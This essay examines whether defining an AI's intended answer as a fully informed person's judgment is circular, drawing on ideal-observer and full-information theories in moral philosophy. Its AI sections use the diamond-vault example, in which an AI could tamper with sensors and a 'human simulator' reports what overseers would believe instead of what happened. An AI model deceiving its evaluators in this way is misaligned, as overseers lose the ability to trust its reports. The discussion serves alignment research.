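# Circularity in defining the intended answer as fully informed human judgment

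## What "fully informed judgment" is meant to define, and how the circle arises

The intended answer to a question is the answer a question-answering AI's designers want it to give. Whenever the people who grade the training answers make a mistake, training rewards a different answer. One way to define the intended answer, called the informed-judgment definition, is as whatever the asker would conclude if fully informed.

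Being fully informed about a matter seems to mean knowing the truth about it, so the definition explains the right answer by pointing to somebody who already has it. Moral philosophers have long had a similar worry. According to ideal observer theory, an act is right if and only if a suitably informed and impartial observer would approve of it. In Roderick Firth's version, the observer knows every non-moral fact. According to full-information theory, a person's good is what they would want for themselves if fully informed. In all of these proposals, the verdict that counts is the one a real person would give after certain imagined changes, such as having more information, having more time and making no errors. These changes make up an idealization, and the dispute is over whether anyone can specify one without using the truth that the verdict is supposed to supply.

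### Why a designer reaches for this definition

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper that calls on psychologists and other social scientists to join research on AI safety, gives reasons for rejecting the simpler standard of people's actual answers. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They also lack specialised knowledge. For example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice can depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions may need more expertise than any one person has. Finally, people have limited mental capacity, and working out the best transit system for a city would exceed anyone's. The paper still holds that a right answer exists even where nobody can give it, and describes it as the answer a person would give if somebody pointed out their biases, gave them access to all the knowledge in the world, and let them think for as long as they liked.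 Alignment, the task of getting AI systems reliably to do what people want, could then mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed".

The paper is mainly about human values, but its definition also covers other subjects. Its examples of statements that a trained system might learn to rank as "better" include "rain falls from clouds". The paper calls the improved person's state reflective equilibrium, a philosopher's term for judgments that have settled after reflection. It says it is unclear whether this concept is well defined for actual humans, who may not have a perfectly rational reasoner underneath their errors. The circularity is a separate problem with the information the person is given, and it would arise even if the person remained intact after being improved.

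Later work on supervising AI systems has the same motive. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) says that ordinary human feedback trains a model on the supervisor's immediate and superficial volition, when the better target would be her extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for roughly what she would want if she knew more and had thought further. Hiring better supervisors only partly solves the problem. Many oversight methods break a hard task into subtasks and assume that a single human can judge each one clearly and correctly, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some subtasks will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Its example is how much weight to give an experiment on one AI model when judging whether another AI is scheming. If two experts disagree about that, their answers give the designer two standards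 when she wants one, so a natural next step is to ask what they would say if they knew everything relevant. But as *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how to direct an AI at the things people care about, notes, it is easier to say that people evaluate things imprecisely than to say what evaluating them more precisely would be.

The definition refers to a person's judgment rather than just the true answer, partly because "the true answer" leaves open how the asker's words apply to the AI's world model, the internal representation of the world it uses to make predictions. A person may think of the world as a collection of rigid objects. An AI, in an example from *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, might represent small parts that move continuously between being separate and being parts of a whole, or it might sort plants by a scheme that has no category "tree". Such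 an AI would have plenty of information about what is in a bag or a garden, but no obvious rule for turning it into a number of objects or trees.

Depression, an example discussed in *The Pointers Problem*, is a harder case. People talk as though it were one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists consider it a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI tracks all of those phenomena in detail but has nothing in its model that corresponds to depression itself, and someone asks it whether a patient is less depressed than last month. Telling the AI to be truthful does not specify which pattern of facts would make "yes" true. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of honest answering that avoids this difficulty by assuming that the AI and its developers use the same variables to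 describe the world. They list this assumption as a limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's world model. Appealing to an informed asker seems to solve the problem, because she would learn everything the AI has learned about the patient and then decide whether the patient is less depressed in her own sense of the word.

### The diamond in the vault

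The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so the AI searches over sequences of actions. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence, people judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI carries out a sequence that scores well. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, producing a video that looks just as good as if the diamond were safe.

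The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The prediction model seems to contain the information needed to answer, since it could hardly predict what a doctored camera will show without somehow representing the doctoring. But it is hard to train the model to report that information, because people can grade its answers only where they can tell what happened. In those cases, a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe after seeing the footage, scores as well as a direct translator, which converts the AI's world model into the human's concepts and reports the result.

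Christiano and colleagues implicitly rely on an informed judge when they say which questions they care about. They restrict themselves to questions that already mean something to the person asking and that would be unambiguous to "someone who understood what was happening in the world". They use the phrase to set borderline cases aside, not as a theory of correctness, but it is a simple version of the informed-judgment definition. It fits the vault example well, since someone who understood that a thief had put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens would say that the diamond is gone.

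The case also shows which part of the idealization carries the weight. One might hope that unlimited thinking time would be enough. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for a human who reasons perfectly from the footage alone:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is the footage, and s is a possible history of the world. O(s) is what the camera would record if s had happened, and P is the person's degree of belief in each history. The person keeps only the histories that would have produced this footage, weighs them by how likely they seemed beforehand, and reads off the answer. If a theft leaves no trace in the footage, this inference gives the wrong answer even though it contains no error, because the history in which nothing happened would produce the same footage and seemed much more likely. The person needs more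 facts, not more time or fewer errors, so the definition now depends on which facts they get.

### How the circle arises

Let J(q, I) be what a judge J concludes about question q from information I. The informed-judgment definition identifies the intended answer with J(q, I) for a suitable I. The definition is circular if deciding which information is suitable requires the intended answer, and each of the obvious ways to specify "suitable" does require it.

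Suppose the information I includes the answer to q, so the judge is told that the diamond is gone. He will then conclude that it is gone. The definition gives the right result, but trivially, because any judge who believes what he is told would reach the same conclusion, without needing wisdom, long reflection or freedom from bias. Whoever prepared the information had to know the intended answer first.

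The alternative is to leave the answer out of I and include only other truths, such as that someone cut a cable at nine o'clock or that the pane in front of the lens is new. These have to be true, or the judge is misinformed. If the definition also covers whether someone cut the cable, the correct answer to that question is what a fully informed asker would conclude, and his information consists of further truths that need the same treatment. This regress can continue forever, return to the question about the diamond, or stop at base facts, which the judge receives at the outset and which are made true by something other than his verdict.

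A defender might reply that the definition covers only the intended answer to the asker's question, and can use the ordinary word "true" for everything else. That stops the regress, but it leaves unexplained why ordinary truth is good enough for the cable and not for the diamond. The defender may have an explanation based on whose words describe the facts, but it isn't part of what "fully informed" means.

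Even if the judge needs only the relevant truths, or enough of them that they do not mislead him, choosing those truths depends on the right answer. Suppose the camera recorded a diamond at ten o'clock, the door stayed locked all night, and the guard saw nobody. A judge who knew only those three facts would be confident that the diamond was still there, but he would be wrong if a thief had taken it through the roof. The facts are misleading because they lead away from the right answer, so anyone who removes them, or adds the hole in the roof to correct them, is already using that answer.

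In a weaker sense, a fact could count as relevant if learning it would change the judge's confidence in either direction. One can test for that without knowing which direction is right, but misleading facts, such as the locked door, pass this test along with corrective ones. The only safe course is then to include everything that passes. That includes the statement that the diamond is gone, so the definition of fully informed judgment becomes trivial again.

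### The circle with two questions

A simplified, made-up case shows what the definition still determines once it refers to itself. A judge must answer two yes/no questions, "is the diamond there?" and "is the camera honest?", where an honest camera is one whose picture matches what is on the pedestal. The footage shows a diamond. There are four possible sets of answers. The definition requires the intended answers to be the ones a judge would give after learning those answers, or whatever part of them his information includes. A set of answers is a fixed point if a judge who hears it would give it back unchanged. The table shows what three judges answer after hearing each set, with the answer about the diamond first and the answer about the camera second.

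| Answers in | Judge who repeats whatever he hears | Judge who, for each question, hears only the answer to the other | Judge who has the footage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| yes / no | yes / no | no / yes | yes / yes |
| no / yes | no / yes | yes / no | yes / yes |
| no / no | no / no | no / no | yes / yes |

In the trivial case, the judge repeats whatever he hears and there are four fixed points, so every possible set of answers satisfies the definition, including the two that contradict the footage. Such a judge did no harm while somebody reliable was supplying the truth, but he rules out no answers when the definition has to supply the truth itself.

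The judge of each question sees the footage, which shows the diamond, and hears only the answer to the other question. If he hears that the camera is honest, he concludes that the diamond is there; if he hears that it is dishonest, he concludes that the diamond is gone. Likewise, he concludes that the camera is honest if he hears that the diamond is there, and dishonest if he hears that it is gone. The mixed sets of answers, yes/no and no/yes, therefore turn into each other and never settle. Only yes/yes and no/no are fixed points. The definition rules out the inconsistent stories and keeps the true one, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining two is true, because the same two fixed points remain whether or not a thief has come.

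One could add a rule that breaks the tie in favour of the more plausible story. Thefts are rare, so the rule would select yes/yes, even after a theft. Christiano and colleagues reach a similar point when they consider penalising an AI during training for giving inconsistent answers to different questions. They suspect that some strategy for answering falsely while looking consistent always exists. They reason that otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, whereas people rely heavily on other preferences, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before, to choose among consistent stories. They call their argument far from watertight, but the two-question case, at least, does have a false consistent story. Logicians have developed formal theories of definitions that contain the term they define, and these theories cover cases like this one, with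 several fixed points and no way to choose among them.

The judge who has only the footage sees a diamond and no sign of tampering, so he says yes/yes whatever answers come in. He therefore has exactly one fixed point. The definition is not circular for him, because his information doesn't include any answers. But after a theft, his fixed point is wrong on both counts. It seems the definition can be either circular, leaving the truth undecided, or non-circular and, in this case, wrong.

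Suppose we add a scale under the pedestal and it reads zero. A judge who sees the footage and trusts the scale concludes that the diamond is gone and the footage is false. If the diamond was stolen and the scale works, the reading corrects his mistake. But if the diamond never moved and the scale is broken, the extra information leads a judge who was right to the wrong conclusion.

Adding "does the scale work?" as a third question does not help, because it still leaves two consistent sets of answers. There are now eight possible sets. The footage shows the diamond, so the camera is accurate exactly when the diamond is there. The scale reads zero, so it works exactly when the diamond is gone. Either the diamond is there, the camera is accurate and the scale is broken, or the diamond is gone, the camera is inaccurate and the scale works. A judge who answers each question after hearing the answers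 to the other two will return both of these sets unchanged, but none of the other six.

Owners of real vaults would rightly keep adding sensors. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent ones, perhaps including cameras that watch one another, but they decline to rely on this because it may fail against a sophisticated enough plan and commits the owner to an arms race against his own AI. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* points out that if the AI helps build the sensors, the owner would have to ask it how the new readings relate to the actual state of the world, which is the kind of question the sensors were meant to settle.

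### Three jobs for one definition

How much the circle matters depends on what the designer wants from the informed judge. The phrase "what the asker would conclude if fully informed" can serve at least three purposes, and writers on AI do not always say which one they mean.

The judge's verdict may serve as evidence of the correct answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses it this way. It studies a person who decides whether to accept a language model's claim by checking details of it, such as individual requirements in a conference schedule. Each claim has a fixed truth value, which neither the person nor the model can look up during the review, and the person may make mistakes. Because the truth doesn't depend on the verdict, one can ask how often the checks go wrong. For example, if a schedule with J requirements contains a conflict, checking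 one requirement at random exposes it with probability at least 1/J, provided the person does the check correctly. Using the verdict as evidence isn't circular, but it also doesn't define the intended answer, because the correct answer existed before the person began.

A more ambitious use of fully informed judgment is to define correctness itself. As Zhang and colleagues note, some formal work on AI debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, treats human judgments as defining what is correct. The judge's error rate is then zero by definition. This is believable for some questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee who decides how much to return. Perhaps nothing settles how much the trustee should return beyond what the members of a given community would say, and the answer may differ between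 communities. But the definition is implausible for the question of whether the diamond has been stolen. A thief who fooled every possible judge would still have the diamond in his bag, and if "every possible judge" excludes judges who know about the bag, that exclusion relies on some standard other than the judges' verdicts. The circularity is most serious for this use, because a definition of correctness cannot rely on correct information without first explaining what makes information correct.

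These two uses of human judgment are easy to confuse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* first describes the right answer as what people would say without their limitations. It then proposes debate and hypothesizes that the arguments most convincing to a human judge will lead to "true, useful answers". This hypothesis has content only if the true answer is something other than that judge's verdict. The paper does not specify whether the true answer is the state of the world or the verdict of a still better-informed judge.

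The remaining job is to fix what the asker's words mean, which most directly addresses the worry about unfamiliar world models. The designer can take the state of the world as given, down to the position of every particle, and ask only which arrangements of particles the asker would call "the diamond is on the pedestal". *The Pointers Problem* suggests something close to this for depression. An AI's estimate should track the true value of what people care about rather than their own estimate of it, because an AI that aimed at their estimate would do best by fooling them. But people still decide what counts as tracking it more accurately. A patient can reasonably believe that a good psychiatrist tracks her depression better than she does, while the psychiatrist still uses "depression" in her sense of the word.

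Even in this role, the informed judge can give the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who explain the flu by miasma, or bad air, and who ask an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present at a party where ten guests fell ill. Intuitively, they would want the AI to say yes if the guests infected one another and no if someone poisoned them, although Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy and would not hold a failure here against any method. A fully informed asker would presumably say no in both cases, having learned that miasma does not exist. The added information has changed how the asker uses the very word it was supposed to help interpret. Even when a word remains in use, as "diamond" surely does, the definition avoids circularity only if the facts given to the judge do not already use that word, so the judge can be told where the carbon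 atoms are but not that the diamond is gone.

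## The case for defining the answer by truth directly

The simplest way to avoid the circularity is to leave the judge out of the definition. On a truth-first view, the intended answer to "is the diamond on the pedestal?" is yes if the diamond is on the pedestal and no if it isn't. A designer still has good reason to ask informed people, because someone who has been inside the vault is more likely to be right about the diamond than someone who has only watched the footage. Their judgment is evidence about the correct answer, but it doesn't make the answer correct.

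Alfred Tarski, the logician who showed in 1933 how to define truth for a formal language, required such a definition to imply a statement like this for every sentence: "Melbourne is in Australia" is true if and only if Melbourne is in Australia. The condition after "if and only if" depends on where Melbourne is, not on anyone's opinion. The informed-judgment definition replaces that condition with a person's verdict. Defenders of the truth-first view think this substitution either fails or achieves nothing. Their oldest argument is Gottlob Frege's.

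### Frege's regress argument

In "The Thought" (1918) Frege, a founder of modern logic, considers the idea that truth is correspondence with reality. To decide whether something is true, one would have to ask whether it is true that it corresponds with reality. That is another question about truth, and answering it by the same definition raises a third. Frege thinks any other definition would fail in the same way, because a definition has to specify characteristics, and one would have to ask whether it is true that they are present. He concludes that the content of the word "true" is probably unique and indefinable.

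Defining truth by informed judgment produces the same series. Suppose "the diamond is gone" is true if and only if a fully informed judge would conclude that it is gone. By the same definition, the claim that she would conclude this is true only if a fully informed judge would conclude that she would, and the definition applies to that claim in turn.

Michael Dummett, in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), replied that the series is endless but harmless, because nobody has to work through it. Anyone who establishes that sea water is salty has also established that "sea water is salty" is true, that it is true that this is true, and so on. The regress would be harmful only if a person had to decide whether it is true that sea water is salty before judging that it is. Stepanians (2003), in *Why Frege Thought It to Be "Probable" That Truth Is Indefinable*, points out that such a rule would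 make every judgment impossible. Heck and May, in *The Birth of Semantics*, add that one can surely ask whether 5 is prime without asking whether it is true that 5 is prime. If one couldn't, a regress would threaten whether or not truth is definable.

Stepanians doubts that Frege intended a regress. On his reading, Frege's complaint is that a good definition replaces a hard question with others that people can answer separately, and a definition of truth cannot do this. If knowledge is justified true belief, then "does Anna know that it is raining?" can be replaced by asking whether she believes it, whether she has good grounds and whether it is raining. Someone with no concept of knowledge could answer all three. But Frege held that thinking that something has a property is the same act as thinking that it is true that it has that property, so any question that a definition of truth supplied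 would also be a question about truth. Frege compared someone who attempts such a definition to a man climbing a treadmill who keeps sinking back to where he started.

This version also has weaknesses, which Stepanians sets out. Bolzano, Russell and Husserl rejected its premise, holding that "it is raining" and "it is true that it is raining" are logically equivalent but different thoughts. And the argument works only against definitions that break a concept down into characteristics, and there are other kinds.

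Kim (2021), in *Frege's Choice*, does find a vicious regress in Frege's text. For Frege, to judge is to acknowledge the truth of a thought. If truth is a property, acknowledging the truth of a thought consists in acknowledging the truth of a further thought, that the first one is true, and so on without end. On Kim's reading, Frege keeps this account of judgment and gives up the assumption that truth is a property. Johnston (2021) also traces the indefinability of truth to the nature of judgment. Heck and May explain that a regress of this sort is vicious if judging is supposed to *consist* in ascribing truth, but harmless if the claim is only that a person who judges takes on further commitments.

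Whether the regress is a problem for the informed-judgment definition depends on the same distinction. If the definition claims only that truth and the judge's verdict always agree, Dummett's reply answers the regress. The diamond is gone, she would conclude that it is gone, and she would conclude that she would conclude this, and these can all be true together. But if her verdict is supposed to *make* the statement true, the diamond's being gone depends on the fact that she would conclude it, which depends on a further verdict, and the series never reaches anything that is true independently of another verdict.

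A defender can stop the series by saying that what the judge would conclude is a fact that doesn't depend on any further verdict. That seems sensible, but it means she accepts a plain fact about how an imaginary person would react while refusing to accept one about whether a diamond is on a pedestal. If anything, the fact about the diamond seems like a better starting point.

Frege's complaint, as Stepanians reads it, can also be made without the disputed premise. "Would a fully informed asker conclude that the diamond is gone?" is no easier to answer than the original question, because the obvious way to answer it is to find out whether the diamond is gone and add that she would know. The definition therefore doesn't give people a separate question to investigate. Being funny, by contrast, may well be response-dependent, meaning that the responses of suitable audiences settle whether a joke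 is funny. Defining funniness by those responses does give people a separate question, because they can watch whether audiences laugh without first deciding whether the joke is funny.

These arguments still allow a designer to define the intended answer by a judge, since "intended answer" is a narrower notion than truth, but they suggest that she will rely on plain facts somewhere. Even Tarski did, according to *On Semantic and Ontic Truth*, an essay on him and Frege. His method lists the objects to which each simple predicate applies and builds up from there. Given what the words mean in English, a list that put Paris and Moscow under "is in Australia" would give the wrong results because of where Paris and Moscow are. The essay calls things being a certain way "ontic truth", and argues that this is what Frege found indefinable, while Tarski defined a property of sentences.

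### Specifying ideal conditions

In *A Realist Conception of Truth* (1996), William Alston objects to epistemic theories of truth, such as Hilary Putnam's and, earlier, C. S. Peirce's, which identify the true with what inquirers would accept under ideal conditions. Such a theory has to say which conditions are ideal. Good conditions for judging a factual claim seem to be those that let a person tell whether it is true. Alston argues that nobody can specify these conditions without using the notion of truth, so the theory presupposes what it was meant to explain.

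The usual specification is that the judge has "all the relevant evidence". Fingerprints on the vault door are relevant to whether there was a theft, but the phase of the moon is not, and the natural explanation is that the fingerprints bear on whether it is true that there was a theft. One could try to define relevance without truth by counting as relevant whatever would change the judge's confidence. But this lets in misleading facts and makes relevance depend on the judge, because an astrologer's confidence does change with the moon. Excluding the astrologer requires a standard for when confidence *should* change. The standards of the judge's community could serve, and one can describe those without mentioning truth. But physicians who believed in miasma counted foul smells as evidence about disease, so a judge with all the evidence by their standards would repeat their mistakes.

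Probability looks more promising. A fact E is relevant to a hypothesis H if learning E changes the probability of H:

P(H | E) ≠ P(H)

If P stands for somebody's degrees of belief, the problem with the astrologer returns. If it stands for something more objective, such as how often diamonds are missing when there are fingerprints like these, then it depends on whether diamonds are actually missing, whatever anybody concludes about them. Even without the word "true", this second reading relies on the independent fact about the diamond that the judge's verdict was supposed to replace.

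The word "all" also causes trouble. If it covers only the evidence that exists, a theft that leaves no trace still fools the judge. If it also covers evidence that a well-placed observer could have gathered, say by spending the night in the vault, someone has to define "well placed". An observer who spent the night facing a picture of the diamond would not qualify, because what she saw did not match what was there.

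The phrase "without errors of reasoning" gives the defender a slightly better case. Heck and May describe Frege's logic as concerned only with rules that lead from true premises to true conclusions. A textbook can list those rules by the forms of the sentences involved, without mentioning truth. But if someone asked why the list includes these rules and not one that infers "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", the answer would be about truth.

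Alston's argument doesn't apply to some parts of an idealization. One can specify unlimited time with a clock and sobriety with a blood test, and neither involves the truth about diamonds. But time and sobriety can't make up for facts missing from the footage. A defender might give up on a general account of "ideal" and list good conditions for each kind of question. For diamonds, the list might be daylight, arm's length and a jeweller's loupe. These conditions don't mention truth, so Alston's argument doesn't apply to the list itself. (Nor does it apply to someone who claims only that truth and ideal acceptance always coincide, without explaining either by the other.) But the defender presumably chose a loupe because it helps people judge diamonds correctly.

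### Enoch's question and Sobel's answer

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what reason there is to idealize the judge. He compared the judge to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery, and that reason for charging it would disappear. Similarly, we inform a judge and remove her biases because informed, unbiased judges are better at finding out something that doesn't depend on them. A theorist who holds that the judge's verdict *makes* the fact cannot give this reason.

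Enoch, who was writing about reasons and values, looked for other justifications that such a theorist might give for idealizing, and Sobel (2009) reviews them in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. One is that idealized verdicts are more plausible than people's actual ones. Enoch answers that a great many theories could be made to produce plausible verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another follows David Lewis in appealing to ordinary practice, since people do trust their desires more when they are well acquainted with the options. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this practice is that people believe acquaintance helps them find out what is really valuable. He concedes that someone who thinks ordinary talk of value is confused, and proposes a tidier replacement, may have an acceptable reason to idealize. Sobel observes that several prominent defenders of idealization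 had offered their theories in this spirit, which weakens Enoch's conclusion a good deal.

Sobel defends subjectivism about well-being, on which something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. He compares informing a person's desires to carefully testing which ice cream somebody likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavours and have the taster cleanse her palate between them. These steps give the taster a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like, and the tester can take them without having an answer in mind. Similarly, if a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Full information gives her what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, so that her desire responds to the option as it is.

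One objection is that the ice-cream test does track an independent fact, which flavour the taster will enjoy most, and that the information only helps her achieve an end she already had. Sobel credits this objection to an anonymous referee. He replies that it isn't Enoch's complaint, because Enoch also challenges theories that allow only information about the means to a person's existing ends. That answers Enoch but does not seem to answer the referee's objection. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch did not accept Sobel's defence. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has since argued that both critics and defenders overlook how much the roles of idealization can differ. He thinks subjectivism itself requires idealizing people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

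For questions of value, then, Enoch's argument is a serious challenge but probably not a refutation. Sobel's answer helps much less with factual questions. He accepts that idealization brings into focus existing facts about what the options would be like. The person's desire then adds a new fact, that one option is better for her. The judge's verdict about the diamond adds no such fact, because an accurate picture of the vault already shows whether the diamond is on the pedestal. Sobel's defence works because there is a truth about how ice cream tastes before anyone prefers it, and the truth-first view likewise holds that there is a truth about where the diamond is before anyone judges.

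Some questions, such as whether a patient is less depressed than last month, fall between taste and diamonds. Sobel's reason does seem to carry over to these, although he doesn't discuss them. Suppose the asker says "yes, less depressed" because she wrongly believes that the patient has started sleeping and seeing friends again. She has applied her word to the patient she imagines, and to learn how it applies to the real one, she needs to know what the real one is like. This is a reason to inform her that doesn't assume a correct answer already exists for her to find. But it covers only the part of the question that concerns her word. She still needs to get the facts right, such as whether the patient is sleeping.

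An AI designer might use a reply that Enoch left open to people who propose to replace ordinary concepts. She could say that she is choosing a target, not analysing the word "true", and that she can choose the verdict of a fully informed asker if she likes. She can, but we can still ask why she prefers this asker to the tired one in front of the screen. If her reason is that the informed asker would be right about the diamond, then she wants the truth about the diamond and is using the informed asker to describe it.

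### What the truth-first view leaves open

The instruction "say what is true" doesn't specify how the asker's words apply to an unfamiliar world model, such as that of the AI with no category for depression. Tarski's statements about Melbourne have the same gap, since they rely on words that already have a meaning.

Someone who puts truth first will reply that this is a problem about meaning. The asker's usage determines which question she has asked, and the world then determines the answer. An interpreter who meets a word with no equivalent in her own language has a hard job, but she doesn't need a new theory of truth. Where usage leaves a case open, there may be no correct yes-or-no answer. If a thief split the diamond and left half of it on the pedestal, a truthful AI should describe what is there and add that whether the diamond is still there depends on what the owner means by "the diamond".

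This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how to find out what a person's usage determines in a case she has never met. A large part of her usage is how she judges cases, so the informed asker still has a smaller role, which is to show, and perhaps partly determine, what she means by "depressed". This is compatible with the truth-first view, provided that her verdict does not also determine the facts about the patient's sleep and company.

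The other drawback of defining the target as truth is that it gives whoever trains the AI no way to score answers about thefts that nobody can detect, so it doesn't help her get a direct translator rather than a human simulator.

The reply is that a definition doesn't have to provide a way to measure the target, and the rival definition, fully informed judgment, doesn't provide one either. The owner can't ask a fully informed version of himself to grade the answers. Under either definition, a designer has to rely on real people and give them better sensors and more time. If she defines the answer by truth, she can explain that this should help because it makes the graders more likely to be right about the diamond. She can also open some vaults afterwards and count the graders' mistakes. That would catch an AI that merely repeats what the footage suggests, but not one that predicts what people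 will believe after the inspection. If no inspection would reveal a theft, neither definition gives the trainer anything to reward.

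## Listing the information so that it leaves the answer out

A defender of the informed-judgment definition can try to remove the circularity and still keep the judge. She lists the facts the judge will receive and excludes every fact of the kind his verdict has to settle. Moral philosophers have used this method since at least the 1950s, and it works fairly well for moral questions.

### Firth's ideal observer

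The best-known version is in Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his account, an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. As Ben-Moshe points out in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, these conditions can't include getting the right results, because that would be circular. Firth instead gives the observer six traits.

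| Trait | What it requires | A judge who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-ethical facts | He knows every fact that isn't a moral one | A judge who doesn't know that the injection was a vaccine |
| Omnipercipient | He pictures every fact and consequence as vividly as if he were perceiving it | A judge who has read the famine statistics but can't imagine hunger |
| Disinterested | He has no stake in any particular person or thing as such | A father judging his own son |
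| Dispassionate | He feels no emotion, such as jealousy, towards particular people as such | A judge who hates the defendant |
| Consistent | He reacts the same way whenever he considers the same act | A judge who is harsher before lunch |
| Otherwise normal | In all other respects he is like an ordinary human being | A judge who cannot feel approval of anything |

The first trait avoids the circularity. Suppose a doctor lies to a dying patient. The observer knows what the doctor said, what the patient was afraid of and what would have happened if the doctor had been honest. He doesn't start out knowing that the lie was wrong, because his list contains no moral facts. He disapproves of the lie, and on Firth's theory his disapproval settles that it was wrong. So whoever drew up the list did not need to know this beforehand.

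The definition also has to describe the observer's reaction without using wrongness, the notion it is defining. The reaction can be a feeling of disapproval, but not the belief that the lie was wrong. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, considers a version in which a virtuous observer would "deem the action to be right". A theorist who uses that wording needs accounts of deeming and virtue that don't rely on rightness.

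Restricting Firth's list to non-ethical facts can still let the answer in if "non-ethical" is defined too loosely. Suppose "Either the vault is empty or lying is wrong" counts as non-ethical because it is partly about a vault. If it is true, an observer who also knows that the vault is full can deduce that lying is wrong. The list therefore has to leave out every statement containing a moral word, even if the word appears in only one half of an "or" statement. This rule is workable but hard to apply to words like "cruel", which both describe and condemn.

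Firth's definition, like a definition of funniness by audiences' responses, gives people a separate question to investigate, namely how someone who knew all about the lie would react to it. Critics object that nobody can take up the viewpoint of an omniscient observer. Kawall replies that people only have to predict the observer's reactions, just as they can predict a bat's behaviour without echolocating. They can be confident, for example, that the observer would react badly to torture. Whether a human mind could hold so much information and remain recognisably human is a separate problem.

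### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Full-information theories use the same device to define a person's good. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process. For example, a man who wants to be a lawyer because he imagines court as a series of brilliant speeches might lose the desire after picturing the paperwork often enough.

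Brandt excludes evaluative language from the process, along with rewards, punishments and the influence of other people's prestige, so the therapist can't tell the man that law would be bad for him. Brandt also limits the information to what the science of the day and publicly accessible evidence support. This limit avoids requiring the whole truth, but it lets in the errors of the day, such as the belief in miasma.

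In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton gives the informed person full factual information, including the laws of nature, and makes him an adviser to his actual self. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. The fully informed Lonnie knows this and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

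It matters that the informed person is an adviser, because information changes what a person needs. The actual Lonnie may badly need a phrasebook that a fully informed Lonnie would have no use for, so asking the informed Lonnie what he wants for himself would give the wrong answer.

Brandt's and Railton's definitions avoid circularity in the same way as Firth's. Brandt's patient learns facts about careers and Railton's adviser learns facts about dehydration, but neither is told that anything is good for the person. David Enoch's question of why anyone should idealize the judge applies to these definitions too, but it concerns the motive for idealizing, not circularity.

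### How the circle may return through the observer's other traits

A critic may accept the list of facts but object to the description of the judge, for instance to the word "impartial". If an impartial judge is one who gives everyone's interests their proper weight, "proper" seems to mean "morally right". Firth avoided this circularity by defining a disinterested judge as one with no particular interests. A judge has a particular interest in something if he wants it because of a property that nobody could define without a proper name or a word such as "I" or "this". A father who wants the accused to go free because the accused is *his* son has such an interest, and one can establish that without making a moral judgment.

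Some biased judges still pass this test. One who favours people with red hair is responding to a property that anyone can describe without names. Disqualifying him because hair colour is morally irrelevant would rely on a moral claim. Firth could answer that a normal human being who knew everything, and pictured everyone's suffering equally vividly, would lose this preference. Perhaps he would, but that answer depends heavily on what "normal" means.

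The same thing happens with relevance. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, so nobody has to select the relevant ones. A fact counts as ethically relevant if it affects the observer's reaction. Brandt, as quoted by Kawall, counts this satisfactory analysis of ethical relevance among the theory's merits. But on this analysis, anything the observer happened to react to would be relevant. Kawall considers an observer whose view of a white lie varies with the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. He replies that nobody has given a reason to expect such reactions, and that the case is as far-fetched as the evil demons epistemologists discuss. His reply seems right as long as the observer is enough like us.

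"Normal" could mean "common". Nobody needs moral knowledge to find out what is common, but the observer might then share any widespread prejudice that information doesn't remove. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, drops the normality requirement. His observer is properly informed, rational and benevolent, and has the simplest psychology that allows him to be all of these. He has no preference for red hair, for example, because he doesn't need one to meet those conditions.

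Campbell's observer instead faces the objection that benevolence is already a moral notion. Firth had left out love and compassion. He didn't think including them would be a logical mistake, but according to Campbell, he believed that whatever these virtues contribute to a person's judgment comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that accompany them. Later critics called versions with such virtues viciously circular, and they would be right if "benevolent" meant "caring about people as one morally should". But Campbell defines it as an impartial concern, for its own sake, for the welfare of conscious creatures. That describes a state of mind, and it avoids the circle if someone can explain welfare without mentioning moral value. A full-information theory might do so, but it would put a second idealized person inside the definition of the first.

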